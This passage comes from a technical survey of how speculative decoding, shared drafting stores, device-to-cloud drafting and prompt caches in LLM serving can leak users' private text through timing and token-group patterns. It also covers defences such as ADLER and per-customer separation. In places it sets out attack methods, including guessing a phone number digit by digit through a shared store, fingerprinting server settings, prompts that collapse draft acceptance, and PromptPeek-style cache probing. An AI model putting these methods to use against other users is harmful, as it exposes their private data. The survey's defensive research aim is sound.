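The recovered pieces are short. The researchers report a leakage rate of more than 25 tokens per second. At exactly 25, three hours would yield 270,000 tokens, an average of 1.35 for each of the 200,000 sequences. The true average must be somewhat higher, because Vicuna, the model they used with REST, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there can be at most 32,000 different one-token sequences. Even at 50 tokens per second, the average would be 2.7.

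The number of sequences is therefore a poor measure of how many sensitive records were recovered. "Thank you for" counts as much as part of a phone number. The researchers do not report how many sequences contained private details, or how many they could join into longer passages.

Names and numbers are also the hardest parts to recover by accident. *Oilbird* (2026) describes a drafter that looks up earlier output from AI agents, whose requests to other software are often nearly identical. Its lookups almost always match, and fail mainly at the few tokens specific to one request, such as a name or an identifier. Someone probing a store of appointment letters would likewise recover the standard wording long before any patient's name, because the model is unlikely to generate that particular name.

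A targeted search, which Wei and colleagues did not test, could do better. Suppose the store contains a customer's name followed by a phone number, and the attacker already knows the name. Because REST searches only its store, the attacker can tell the model to write the name and a guess at the first digit. If the guess is right, the digit matches the draft and arrives in a group with the next token. If each digit is one token, each position takes at most ten tries, so a ten-digit number would take at most 100 tries instead of up to ten billion. This assumes that REST drafts from the right record, which is more likely after an unusual name than after a common phrase.

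### Inferring LADE's settings

Two settings control LADE's table of n-grams. N is the n-gram size, counting the first token, so each candidate draft has N − 1 tokens. G is the number of candidates that LADE keeps for each first token.

Wei and colleagues found N by asking the model to repeat the letter A 60 times. Once the repetition starts, every guess succeeds, and each iteration yields the maximum of N − 1 tokens. When N was 4, 5 and 6, the longest groups had 3, 4 and 5 tokens, respectively.

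To find G, they forced the drafter to miss by having the model repeat a cycle of sentences that all began with "I run", such as "I run to the grocery shop" and "I run as fast as cars". LADE stores what follows "run" in each sentence and discards the least recently used candidate when its storage is full.

With G set to 3, a cycle of two or three sentences fits in the table, and the guesses keep succeeding. In a cycle of four, the table holds only the endings of the second, third and fourth sentences when the first comes round again, so LADE cannot guess the first ending. Storing that ending again pushes out the second, which is needed next, so the misses continue. The researchers saw a miss at every seventh token, right after "run". G is the largest number of sentences that does not produce these regular misses.

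The same approach should work on other drafters. With a conventional draft of γ tokens, the longest group has γ + 1 tokens, unless the server shortens drafts when it is busy. Wei and colleagues note that such settings can be a company's intellectual property, but operators of standard engines often use published defaults. The settings may be more useful to a network eavesdropper, who could build a close copy of a service with them and record fingerprints on that copy.

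### Stores that collect users' text

REST's store was fixed in advance. Several newer drafters build their stores from text that passes through the server, so they can use one user's response to draft text for another user.

*SuffixDecoding* (Oliaro, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a drafter with two suffix trees, which are indexes that quickly find earlier occurrences of a run of tokens. One tree covers the current request, and the other covers responses to previous requests. The design suits agents that repeatedly produce similar text. It made generation 5.3 times as fast in a system that writes database queries.

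Snowflake, where three of the four researchers worked, later brought the method to vLLM. Snowflake's *SuffixDecoding at Production Scale with Arctic Inference and vLLM* (2025) describes a single shared tree for responses from all previous requests. The tree kept up to 100,000 responses by default, according to *Suffix Decoding*, in the documentation for Snowflake's Arctic Inference software. The vLLM code that called this software passed it a request number and the tokens, but nothing to identify the customer.

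vLLM has since replaced this version with one that runs on the graphics processor. The current documentation page, vLLM's *Suffix Decoding*, openly describes the problem. Any request can draft from any other request's response, even if the operator has assigned them different values of "cache_salt", a setting that separates customers' prompt caches. The developers add that the number of accepted tokens shows in the decoding speed. An earlier vLLM page on the method had no such warning.

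The new store holds one million tokens by default and discards the oldest first. If responses average 500 tokens, it holds 2,000 responses, and a server producing 2,000 tokens per second would replace them all in about eight minutes. At the same rate, replacing the 100,000 responses allowed by the old default would have taken about seven hours, so an attacker now has much less time to find a particular response.

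According to NVIDIA's *N-Gram Speculative Decoding in TensorRT‑LLM*, operators can set TensorRT-LLM's n-gram drafter to use one pool for all requests or a separate pool for each. The pool also includes text from prompts, so a shared one could expose documents that users submit as well as the answers they receive. A change proposed on GitHub (2026) would let another TensorRT-LLM drafter, which uses suffix matching, search across requests.

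llama.cpp, an engine that many people run on their own computers, has a similar option. llama.cpp's *speculative.md* describes a drafter that stores a short numerical code for each n-gram, together with the token that followed it. All requests on the server share this table. The codes hide the text from someone who inspects the table, but not from a user who watches which guesses succeed.

No one appears to have published an attack that recovers another user's text from these shared stores. The risk follows from their design, and the REST experiment shows that the basic method works. However, a correct draft is harder to interpret in the new systems. vLLM's drafter also searches the user's own prompt and response, so if an attacker tells the model to repeat a guessed phone number, the draft may succeed because the number is in the attacker's own prompt. The attacker would have to get the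 model to write the number without supplying it in that form first. vLLM also fills empty places in a draft with the last token, so a repeated token can be accepted without any match in the store.

### Drafters trained on live traffic

Other companies keep adjusting the drafter's weights as users' requests come in. Together AI's *Aurora* (2026) presents an open-source system that learns from live traffic and runs 1.25 times as fast as one with a well-trained but fixed drafter. Baseten's *Live draft model training for speculative decoding* reports a median increase of 20% in the acceptance rate, and increases of more than 100% for some narrow kinds of traffic.

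Baseten sends the target model's internal representations straight to the training process without storing them. The company presents this as a way to train drafters for customers who do not let it retain data. But that data still changes the drafter's weights, and a drafter that sees an unusual string often enough might memorise it. Baseten does not specify whether different customers' traffic trains the same drafter. With Aurora, that depends on the operator's setup.

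Extracting text from a trained drafter would probably be harder than extracting it from a lookup drafter's store. A lookup drafter can propose only passages it has stored, but a trained drafter can also predict text that was not in its training data, so one accepted draft doesn't show that the drafter trained on that text. An attacker would need to show that the drafter predicts a particular string better than a similar drafter that was not trained on it. No published experiment appears to have tested this using acceptance patterns.

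| Drafter | What users share | Separation by customer | Evidence of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A fixed store of text | None | Demonstrated with public text |
| vLLM suffix decoding | Recent responses | None, but operators can turn the store off | Developers acknowledge an effect on speed |
| TensorRT-LLM n-gram | Prompts and responses, if the pool is shared | Optional separate pool for each request | Follows from the design |
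| llama.cpp shared n-gram table | Codes for n-grams, with the next token | None | Follows from the design |
| Baseten live training | Possibly the drafter's weights | Not specified | Possible in principle |
| Aurora | The drafter's weights, if customers use the same one | Up to the operator | Possible in principle |

### Public or cleaned data

Wei and colleagues recommend putting only public text in a drafting store and removing personal details such as names and addresses. They did not measure how this would affect the share of drafted tokens accepted, but a test by Oliaro and colleagues gives some idea. They filled a store with 4,000 responses from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and used it to draft database queries. In their simulation, the model accepted 8% of drafted tokens, and generation was 1.5 times as fast as without speculation. With a store of only 500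 responses from the database task, the model accepted 20%, and generation was 2.6 times as fast as without speculation.

A public store can therefore greatly reduce the speedup if its text doesn't resemble what the model is generating. *Cacheback* (2025) offers a compromise, an n-gram table that starts with frequent phrases from large training collections and then adds tokens from new responses. Turning off the updates would keep users' text out of the table, but it would also remove the method's main benefit, which depends on recent phrases coming up again.

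Google Cloud's *From research to production* describes a way to clean the data used to train drafters. Engineers choose datasets that resemble the customer's traffic, extract the prompts and filter out personal information. The target model then generates new answers for training the drafter. These answers can still repeat anything the filter missed, and a filter for personal information may not catch trade secrets. LMSYS's *SpecForge v0.3.0* (2026) avoids customer data with published drafters trained only on open data. The gains that Together AI and Baseten report suggest how much speed an operator might give up by not adapting the drafter to live traffic.

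### Separate stores for each customer

Separate stores may reduce speed less than using public data would. Oliaro and colleagues tested a store of chat responses, adding the answers to new database questions as they went. After 500 questions, it performed almost as well as the store built for the task. A customer with repetitive work could therefore recover most of the speed with a fairly small store, although the first few hundred requests would be slower.

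Customers with varied conversations may lose more speed. When the researchers enlarged a store of general chat or programming responses from 256 to 10,000, the acceptance rate barely changed but the speedup kept growing. They attribute the steady rate to the method shortening its drafts when it finds only short matches. An operator who checks only the acceptance rate could therefore miss the slowdown from splitting one large store into many small ones.

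A separate store for each request offers the strongest protection but can reduce the speedup. On six of the seven steps in Snowflake's database system, the tree of past responses gave a larger speedup than the tree for the current request alone. All those past responses came from the same system, so a separate store for each customer would keep this advantage. Sharing past responses between requests does not always help. In the vLLM pull request that proposed suffix decoding, the contributor reported that the method performed better on a benchmark of 400 to 500 examples when the store of past responses was turned off, perhaps because the store was too small.

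Trained drafters can also be kept separate for each customer. Nebius' *Train the draft model for your workload* describes a service that trains a drafter on a single customer's traffic, so the drafter adapts to that customer without mixing in other companies' data.

But a cloud provider's customer is often a company with many users. If a hospital runs a chatbot through one account, all its patients may share a drafting store even when no other company can use it. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) notes the same limit for prompt caches, where separating customers prevents reuse between accounts but does not protect users within one account from each other. To protect its patients from each other, the hospital would need a separate store for each patient or conversation.

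## Rejected drafts sent from a device to the cloud

In the attacks described so far, the drafter and the target model run on the same server, and an outsider has to infer the text from counts, sizes and times. Some newer designs move the drafter to the user's phone or laptop. This small model reads the user's private documents, while a large model in the cloud reads only a "public view" that the user has approved, such as the question alone. The device sends its drafts to the cloud for checking, so the cloud provider receives the drafted words themselves, including those its model rejects. Encrypting the connection does not hide them from the provider, which is the recipient.

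### A bank balance in a rejected draft

*Answer-Only Disclosure*, by Yuan and colleagues, gives the example of someone who wants to transfer $5,000 and asks if there is enough money in the account. The small model has read the bank statement stored on the device, so it drafts a reply that starts with "Yes" and gives the balance, $12,480. The cloud model has not seen the statement, so it rejects the draft and says the answer depends on the balance. This reply contains nothing private, but the provider's server has already received the balance in the draft.

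Removing the balance from the prompt would not prevent this leak, because the small model writes its drafts from the original document. Checking the answers would not reveal the leak either, because the acceptance rule ensures that they follow the cloud model's own probabilities, given only the public view. The original document cannot improve the answers, since it affects only the drafts and, through them, the speed.

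Yuan and colleagues proved that the messages can reveal an entire secret while the answer reveals none of it. Let X be the secret, V the public view, Y the answer and T the transcript, meaning everything the cloud receives. For some pairs of models, Y is independent of X, but

I(X; T | V, Y) = H(X).

The left side is the information the transcript adds for someone who already has the public view and the answer, and the right side is the entropy of the secret.

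The proof needs only a one-token answer and a secret that is either 0 or 1. The small model drafts token a₀ if the secret is 0 and token a₁ if it is 1. The cloud model gives all its probability to a third token, b. It therefore rejects either draft and always outputs b, but the provider can tell from the draft which secret the device holds.

Real drafts can carry much more than one bit. Qwen2.5, the model family used in the paper, has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, so one token can carry up to 17.2 bits and a five-token draft up to 86. For five-token drafts, the token count that a network eavesdropper tries to estimate carries at most 2.58 bits per iteration.

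### The planted-secret audit

To test whether ordinary models leak this way, Yuan and colleagues inserted a random six-digit account code into each of 96 documents. Half the questions asked for the code, and the rest asked about something else in the document. A small Qwen2.5 model read the document and drafted five tokens at a time. A 7-billion-parameter model, which was given only the question and not the document, checked the drafts.

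The code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of the 48 sessions that asked for it, all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts. With so few sessions, the true rate could be from about 3% to 23%. The drafts never exposed the full code in the 48 sessions that asked about something else. The audit did not count partial exposures, and if each digit is one token, one draft could not hold the whole code.

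Working alone, the small model gave the code in 47 of the 48 sessions. It probably leaked the code less often as a drafter because the cloud model replaced its first few words, so its later drafts had to continue a different answer.

### Published designs that send private drafts

The audit used exact speculative decoding, whose answers don't depend on the private document. A useful personal assistant needs a different acceptance test, and *SpecSteer* (Lv, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides one that lets private details through. Suppose the small model drafts the name of a restaurant the user likes. The cloud model gives the name a low probability because it doesn't have the user's private data. SpecSteer compares that probability with the one from a second copy of the small model, which runs in the cloud without that data. If the copy gives the name an equally low probability, SpecSteer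 accepts it.

At a lenient setting, the cloud accepted 74% to 86% of drafted tokens, compared with 29% to 40% under the ordinary rule, and generation was 2.36 times as fast as with the cloud model alone. The user's history stays on the device, which is why Lv and colleagues say the method preserves privacy. But the device sends the cloud the token IDs of every draft, and anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn those back into words. Accepting more drafted tokens only puts more of the private text in the answer, where the user can at least see it.

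Other designs meant to protect privacy have the same gap. *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Speech Emotion Captioning via Token-Level Speculative Decoding in Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes a system that keeps voice recordings on the device. But when the device's model is uncertain, the device sends the cloud a processed representation of the sound and its draft description of the speaker's emotions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*, encrypt the traffic between device and cloud, but acknowledge that this does not hide the data from the cloud itself. Their device also sends its drafts to the cloud for checking.

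*Answer-Only Disclosure* also lists AsymSpec among the designs that send private drafts. *AsymSpec* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the drafter a full document and the target model a compressed version, but it does this to save computation, and it reports speeds measured on a single accelerator. Drafts that stay on one machine reveal nothing to a second party, but AsymSpec would send private drafts to the cloud if an operator moved its drafter to users' devices.

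### Sending probabilities or single tokens

A device can contribute private knowledge without sending drafts. In *CoGenesis* (2024), an early split design, the large model in the cloud receives only the general instruction, the small model on the device also receives the personal context, and the system combines their outputs. Combining them in the cloud requires the device to upload its model's probabilities for the next token, while a device that combines them itself sends back only the token it has chosen.

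In *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the leak on medical questions. They checked how many tokens from the key private facts appeared among the 100 most probable tokens at each step. When the device uploaded its probabilities, they exposed 56.6% of the private tokens. When it sent only its chosen tokens, the cloud model's own predictions still contained 43.0%. The second figure overstates the leak because it includes tokens that the cloud model could have predicted from the question alone.

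Their defence, CoVeil, uploads a probability only if its effect on the choice of token justifies the exposure. It reduced the first figure by about three quarters, with almost no loss of accuracy. It reduced the second only to 40.4%, because the device must still send one token at every step. CoVeil sets no mathematical limit on what the cloud can learn.

Sending one token at a time is also slow. *CoSteer* (2025) sends the cloud only the final token at each step. In a test by Lv and colleagues, even a streamlined version generated text at 0.71 times the speed of the cloud model alone.

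### When the cloud writes the draft

Another idea is to reverse the roles. The cloud drafts from its own probabilities, which contain nothing private, and the device uses the private document to accept or replace each token. The device then sends nothing beyond the answer, but it becomes much harder to limit what the answer reveals.

Such limits usually come from a running total, kept by the device, of how far the private document moves each token's probabilities away from the public ones. *DP-Fusion* (2025) uses token-level accounting to bound how strongly sensitive text can influence one model's output. In the reversed arrangement, however, the cloud sees both its own draft and the token that replaced it.

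Suppose the cloud gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and the private document changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The usual measure of such a change, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is only 0.02 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) But one time in ten, the cloud drafts "no" and the device replaces it with "yes". Without private information the device would accept every draft, so a single replacement proves that the document affected the answer.

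Yuan and colleagues show that the divergence for the draft and answer together is therefore infinite, however small it is for the answer token alone. The probability that any replacement occurs is still at most the sum of the total variation distances at all positions. In the example, the distance is 0.1 per token, so this limit reaches 100% after ten tokens.

### How ADLER limits the messages

Yuan and colleagues avoid both problems with a protocol called ADLER. The device sends the public view once. The cloud then streams its most probable continuation, up to eight tokens at a time, along with the probabilities of its top 64 candidates at each position. The device chooses its own token at every position, using these probabilities and the private document. It sends nothing until one of its choices differs from the cloud's token or eight in a row have matched. It then sends the answer so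 far, and the cloud continues from there.

In the bank example, the cloud's first token is "It", but the device chooses "Yes" and sends only that word, so the cloud never receives a draft or a rejected token. Every message is a prefix of the final answer, and the cloud's earlier replies determine where each message ends, so the provider learns nothing from the transcript that it could not learn from the answer. This holds even if the provider deliberately sends misleading probabilities.

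A disagreement also no longer proves that the device used private information. The cloud always proposes the token it rates most likely, while the device samples at random, so their choices would sometimes differ even without a private document.

The provider still receives the answer, which may contain the balance. ADLER uses a budget to limit how much the answer reveals. To choose a token, the device multiplies the cloud's probability for each candidate by a factor that depends on how the private document changes the small model's predictions. Suppose the cloud gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "It" 0.8, and reading the bank statement makes "Yes" nine times as likely for the small model but leaves "It" unchanged. At full strength, the basic version of the rule gives weights of 1.8 and 0.8, so the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.69. This token uses 0.57 nats of the budget.

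The device keeps a running total of these charges. When the budget runs low, it weakens the factor, and when the budget runs out, it follows the cloud's probabilities. The budget limits the average amount of information the provider gains about the private document.

A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats, so a budget of 16 nats cannot guarantee that it stays secret. With a budget of 4 nats, the provider's chance of guessing the code is at most 34%. To keep that chance below one in a thousand, the budget would have to be about 0.006 nats. Budgets add up over answers about the same document, so ten answers at 4 nats each have a combined limit of 40 nats.

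In the audit, ADLER sent the code to the cloud only as part of an answer. With a budget of 4 or 16 nats, no answer contained the code, though the proof does not guarantee this at 16 nats. Without a limit, 46 of 48 answers contained the code the user had asked for, so the provider received it too.

### What the budget does to accuracy

Yuan and colleagues tested ADLER on 300 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with every number hidden from the cloud. The table shows the share of correct answers when the device ran a model with 0.5 billion or 1.5 billion parameters and the cloud ran one with 7 billion.

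| Method | 0.5B device model | 1.5B device model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud alone, without the numbers | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Device alone | 41.0% | 67.0% |
| ADLER, 16 nats | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| ADLER, no limit | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| Program written by the cloud and run on the device | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Cloud with the full problem | 91.8% | 91.8% |

Without a limit, ADLER is almost as accurate as uploading the whole problem, but the average charge is 72 nats with the smaller device model and 52 with the larger one. With a limit of 16 nats, it is far less accurate than the device model alone, because the device soon uses up the budget and then follows a cloud model that does not have the numbers. In a single run with the smaller model and a stricter scoring method, accuracy was 6% with a limit of 32 nats, 49% with 64, and 75% without a limit.

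The program is a good alternative for this kind of task. The cloud writes a short function with placeholders for the hidden numbers, and the device runs it offline on the real ones. The provider learns nothing beyond the public view, but the program's accuracy is 14 to 16 percentage points lower than ADLER's when ADLER has no limit.

Questions about documents don't reduce to a calculation in this way, and a budget of 16 nats does less damage there because the answers are short. The gains are also smaller. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the cloud saw only the question and the device used the smaller model. ADLER with 16 nats scored 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.097 for the cloud alone and 0.150 for the device alone.

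### Communication time and what timing still reveals

ADLER contacts the cloud less often than a design that sends every token. For an average GSM8K answer, it needed 52 requests instead of 292. Yuan and colleagues calculated that, on a 10-megabit-per-second connection with a 100-millisecond round trip, this cut communication time from 29.6 to 5.4 seconds, or to 4.0 seconds if the cloud sent up to 16 tokens at a time. An ordinary request, or one for a program, would take 0.1 seconds. These figures exclude both models' computing time.

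Deployment also depends on the provider, whose cloud service must return probabilities for its top candidate tokens, continue from a supplied prefix and cache earlier computation for reuse. According to the paper, hosted services currently offer only some of these features.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers the content of the messages but not their timing. The device's computation depends on the private document, so the delay before each request may reveal something about it, such as its length. A network eavesdropper can also observe a new kind of speculation trace. Each request marks a disagreement or the end of a block, and its size may reveal how many tokens the device has added since the last one.

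### Checking drafts without reading them

*A Novel Hat-Shaped Device-Cloud Collaborative Inference Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) combines speculative decoding with a large model split into three parts. The device runs the first and last parts, so the cloud receives the model's internal representations instead of tokens. These representations still depend on the private text, and Li, Liu and colleagues treat it as a risk in their system that someone could reconstruct the text from them.

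Cryptography offers stronger protection. In *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025), the device drafts with a public model. The device and the server then run the server's private model together on encrypted data, so the server can check the draft without learning the draft or the prompt. Speculation is especially worthwhile here because processing eight tokens this way takes only about 1.2 times as long as processing one. It made encrypted generation 2.1 to 6.0 times as fast.

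Even so, with four-token drafts and a fast connection, one layer of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model took 7.1 seconds. At that rate, the model's 32 layers would take almost four minutes for one iteration, which yields at most five tokens.

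## What customers sharing a server can learn about each other

Customers of a cloud service share processors as well as network connections. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, so how fast each customer's tokens arrive depends partly on the other requests in the batch.

### How one customer's drafts delay another

In each iteration, the server runs the target model once for the whole batch, and no request gets its next tokens until that run ends. Drafted tokens make the run longer, and Kozyrakis (2026), in *Cadence*, calls this extra time the speculation externality. Every request waits for it, but only requests whose drafted tokens are accepted benefit.

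Suppose an iteration takes 20 milliseconds without drafts and 30 with them. A request that gains three tokens per iteration receives one every 10 milliseconds on average, twice as fast as without drafts. A request whose drafts keep failing receives one only every 30 milliseconds. Drafts speed up only the requests that average more than 1.5 tokens per iteration. In one iteration with 112 requests, Kozyrakis found that SGLang's default speculation raised throughput by 13% but made 26% of the requests slower.

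The delay is small on a quiet server, where reading the weights takes most of the time. According to *TableTune* (2026), extra tokens add little time on an H100 chip until a run contains about 300 tokens. With four-token drafts, each request contributes five tokens, so 60 requests would reach that point. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) finds that speculation in vLLM typically lowers the fixed part of the delay but raises the part that grows with load. On a busy server, each customer's delay therefore depends more on other customers' activity when speculation is on.

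### What a co-tenant could infer from token timing

A customer can request a long response and record the time between its tokens. If every draft has the same length, the customer can learn little from these times about the acceptance rates of others on the same server. The target model processes every token in a draft whether it accepts all of them or none, so the run takes about the same time either way.

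The acceptance rate affects how long a request stays in the batch. Under the constant-rate formula with four-token drafts, a 500-token response takes about 149 iterations at an acceptance rate of 0.8 and 258 at 0.5. A co-tenant who noticed the request arrive and leave could estimate the number of iterations. To infer the acceptance rate, the co-tenant would also need to know the response's length, because a long, predictable response can take as many iterations as a short, unpredictable one.

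Some servers adjust draft length to load. vLLM's documentation gives an example that drafts three tokens for up to 64 active requests, one for up to 128, and none above that. A customer whose largest groups of tokens shrink from four to two can infer that the server has become busier, but not what anyone is writing.

What a customer observes depends more directly on other people's text when requests compete to have their drafts checked, as they do with DSpark in vLLM. In one configuration of a similar design in *SpecPilot* (2026), 24 requests shared a checking budget of 192 tokens, an average of eight each. A customer who kept repeating the same request at temperature zero might see the tokens arrive in smaller groups when other customers' text became more predictable. But this would reflect the combined predictability of up to 23 other requests and would not reveal any words.

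Kozyrakis's controller avoids this competition by using the same acceptance curve, measured in advance, for every request. But it limits the length of each run to protect whichever request is closest to its maximum allowed delay. Requests with many failed drafts approach that maximum sooner, so unusually short runs could be a sign that someone's drafts were failing.

Any such signal would be faint. In a test on vLLM, *Callo* (2026) found that each extra token from another request added 0.148 milliseconds to a shared run, while generating an output token took 26.3 milliseconds. If a drafted token adds about as much time, adding four to one customer's draft would lengthen everyone's gap by 0.6 milliseconds, or about 2%. *Where the Savings Go* measured a larger spread, about one millisecond, in the arrival times of responses from a single run behind an encrypted proxy. Averaging 25 gaps would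 reduce independent errors of one millisecond to 0.2 milliseconds, small enough to detect the change. But query fingerprinting depends on the order of the token counts, which averaging would erase.

No one appears to have recovered another customer's prompt or response through delays caused by speculation. The closest demonstrated attacks use other signals. *Where the Savings Go* cites one in which the attacker uses the timing of their own tokens to estimate how full the server's cache is and choose the best moment for a denial-of-service attack. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports that a customer using a different graphics processor from the victim's in the same machine can infer the length of the victim's response and whether the model refused the request, using a signal from the machine's main memory.

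### Prompts that make drafts fail

Outsiders can also deliberately lower the acceptance rate. Three 2026 papers, *Mistletoe*, *Speedbumps* and *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues), describe short additions to a prompt that make the target model reject more drafted tokens. All three use a gradient-based search to find these additions, which requires a copy of the target model and at least some access to the drafter.

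| Attack | Added text | Main slowdown | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mistletoe* | 20 tokens, chosen for each prompt | Average speedup fell by 48% to 52%, depending on the task | Less natural wording in one test |
| *Speedbumps* | 20 tokens, chosen for each task | Average speedup fell by 12.2% to 36.8%, depending on the task | Usually much worse answers |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 tokens, chosen on maths problems | Average time per answer rose by 62.3%, from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds | Accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.2% |

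The percentages measure different things. In one of *Mistletoe*'s tests, EAGLE-3 slowed from 5.47 to 1.83 times the speed of ordinary generation on maths problems, so each token took about three times as long. At temperature 1, *Speedbumps* reduced EAGLE-3's speedup on news summaries from 2.78 to 0.96, making it slightly slower than generation without speculation.

Longer answers can exaggerate the effect. When Wang and colleagues reused their added text on programming problems, the time per answer rose by 141.8%, but tokens per second fell by only 30.5%, so most of the extra time probably came from longer answers.

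The attacks may also be easier to notice than their descriptions suggest. *Mistletoe* is designed to preserve the quality of the answers, but in its EAGLE-3 test on maths problems, the answers' perplexity rose from 2.5 to 49.2. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, so the answers became much less natural.

Wang and colleagues argue that such prompts would slow down other customers' requests in the same batch, but they did not measure this, and *Speedbumps* tested only one request at a time. If draft lengths are fixed, failed drafts do not make each run longer, but they keep the attacked request in the batch for more iterations, so the other requests share the processor with it for longer.

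These attacks waste time and money but do not in themselves reveal secrets, a distinction that the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also makes. However, the results show that an outsider who supplies part of a prompt can alter the speculation trace. One defence that Wang and colleagues suggest is to turn speculation off when a request's acceptance rate drops sharply, but this would itself be visible because every later iteration would yield exactly one token.

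### Prompt caches do leak between customers

Researchers have shown that caching, another way to speed up language models, can leak information between customers. Servers often store the intermediate results they compute for a prompt. When a later prompt begins with the same text, called a prefix, the server reuses those results and produces the first token sooner. If customers share this cache, an attacker can infer from a fast first token that someone else recently sent the same prefix.

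Measurements in *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) show that the difference is larger, and so easier to detect, with longer prefixes and larger models. It is smaller on faster chips and busier servers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, used a shared cache to reconstruct whole prompts. Their attack, PromptPeek, recovers a prompt one token at a time. It sends several guesses for the next token, mixed with filler requests, and identifies the correct guess from the order of the responses instead of the time to the first token. The SGLang scheduler they attacked gave priority to the request with the longest cached prefix, so the response to a correct guess came back early.

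With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, PromptPeek recovered all or part of the user's input in 99% of cases when the attacker knew the surrounding template. It recovered the template in 98% of cases when the attacker knew the input, and succeeded in 95% of cases when the attacker knew neither. An attacker who knew the template needed only 60 requests in total to find a user's gender, age, weight and height. SGLang has since changed its default, and according to *Where the Savings Go*, version 0.5.16 processes requests in order of arrival. This removes the signal PromptPeek used, but cache hits still save time.

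vLLM had a similar problem. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a leak through the time to the first token. It rates the severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10, and lists version 0.9.0 as the fix. Upgrading does not by itself separate customers, however. The experiments in *Where the Savings Go* detected text from other accounts on version 0.26.

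An operator can separate customers by giving each one a different salt, a value that vLLM includes when it labels cached text. The same prefix then gets a different label for each customer, so customers can reuse their own cached results but not each other's. Pennas and colleagues cite a study of real prompts in which 9% to 60% of requests shared a prefix with another request from the same user, compared with up to 30% across users.

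### Why hiding cache hits is difficult

Several researchers have tried to hide cache hits while keeping the cache shared. Pennas and colleagues let customers share prefixes until the reuse looks suspicious, and report up to 70% more reuse than with separate caches. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) proposes adding random delays to responses, among other measures.

*Where the Savings Go*, published in November 2026, shows why a server can't hide a cache hit by delaying only the response to the request that caused it. The attacker sends a probe, a request that contains the guessed text, followed by several "listener" requests that ask for one token each. If the guessed text is in the cache, the server skips processing that text, and every listener behind the probe finishes earlier, even if the probe's own response is delayed. In one test, a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 listeners finish 68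 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Each listener gained the full saving because they were all waiting for the same work.

The researchers measure success by the attacker's advantage, which is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance of answering "cached" when it is not. On a server replaying real traffic at up to half its capacity, a single probe had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. If both cases are equally likely, an advantage of 0.98 lets the attacker be right 99% of the time. If only one in 1,000 guessed texts is cached, the researchers can guarantee only that at least 14% of "cached" answers are correct.

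The cache hits also sped up responses already in progress. Sixteen of them received their next six tokens 8 to 279 milliseconds sooner, depending on the length of the cached text. Token timing can therefore reveal another customer's prompt, but this difference comes from the cache and is far larger than the 0.6 milliseconds estimated above for a change in draft length.

Random delays of 20 milliseconds, the proposed level, had little effect. Reducing the attack's advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required an average delay 9 to 16 times as long as the time saved. Pennas and colleagues' scheme allows the first reuse between customers, which the attack detected with an advantage of about 0.98. The scheme then flags suspicious text, and these flags were almost as easy to detect.

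Heavy traffic makes these attacks less reliable but does not rule them out. On a live vLLM server, *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) found that simpler measurements became much less reliable as soon as sustained competing traffic began, but their reliability did not fall steadily as traffic increased. The researchers do not consider this loss of reliability a defence. *Isonomy* (2026) adds that on a service with several servers, a hit can also change which server handles the probe, which gives the attacker another signal.

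The central theorem in *Where the Savings Go* is that any benefit a customer can observe from other people's text also reveals information about that text. Suppose five other accounts have sent a prefix, and no attacker may have an advantage above 0.01. Replacing the prefix with new text in one account's requests can then change the distribution of what a customer observes by at most 0.01 in total variation distance. Replacing it in all five accounts' requests can change the distribution by at most 0.05, and leaves the customer nothing to share. If waiting times range from zero to one second, sharing can therefore save the customer at most 50 milliseconds on average, or nothing if no leakage is allowed.

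The provider can still save energy by reusing cached work. The researchers describe a server that skips the cached work but holds each response until a server without sharing would have released it, so customers see no difference. Because the provider cannot know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, it has to add safety margins, which reduce capacity.

### Applying the argument to speculation

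Part of this argument, its standard for security, also applies to speculative decoding. The standard requires that a customer's observations have the same probabilities whatever text another customer sent. Speculation can violate it because a predictable response leaves the batch earlier than an unpredictable one of the same length.

The theorem's limit on benefits does not apply to an ordinary drafter, such as a small model or EAGLE. These drafters speed up a response because the response itself is predictable, whereas a cache hit saves one customer time because of another customer's text. An operator can therefore remove the most direct link between customers by fixing draft lengths, without giving up speculation. Some timing differences might remain on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, so the time for a run depends on the text itself.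 The theorems do not cover such models.

The limit does apply to drafting stores that pool text from different customers, because one customer's stored response can then speed up another's. By the same step-by-step replacement, a shared store that leaks nothing could not use one customer's text to speed up another's responses. Separate stores for each customer prevent this sharing, as salts do for prompt caches.

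Shared checking budgets are a mixed case, because each customer has their own drafts but how the budget is divided among them depends on how predictable everyone's text is. An operator could give each request a fixed share and choose the likeliest tokens only within that share. This would stop one customer's text from affecting another's share, but it would lose some of the speed gained by moving the budget to where it is most useful.

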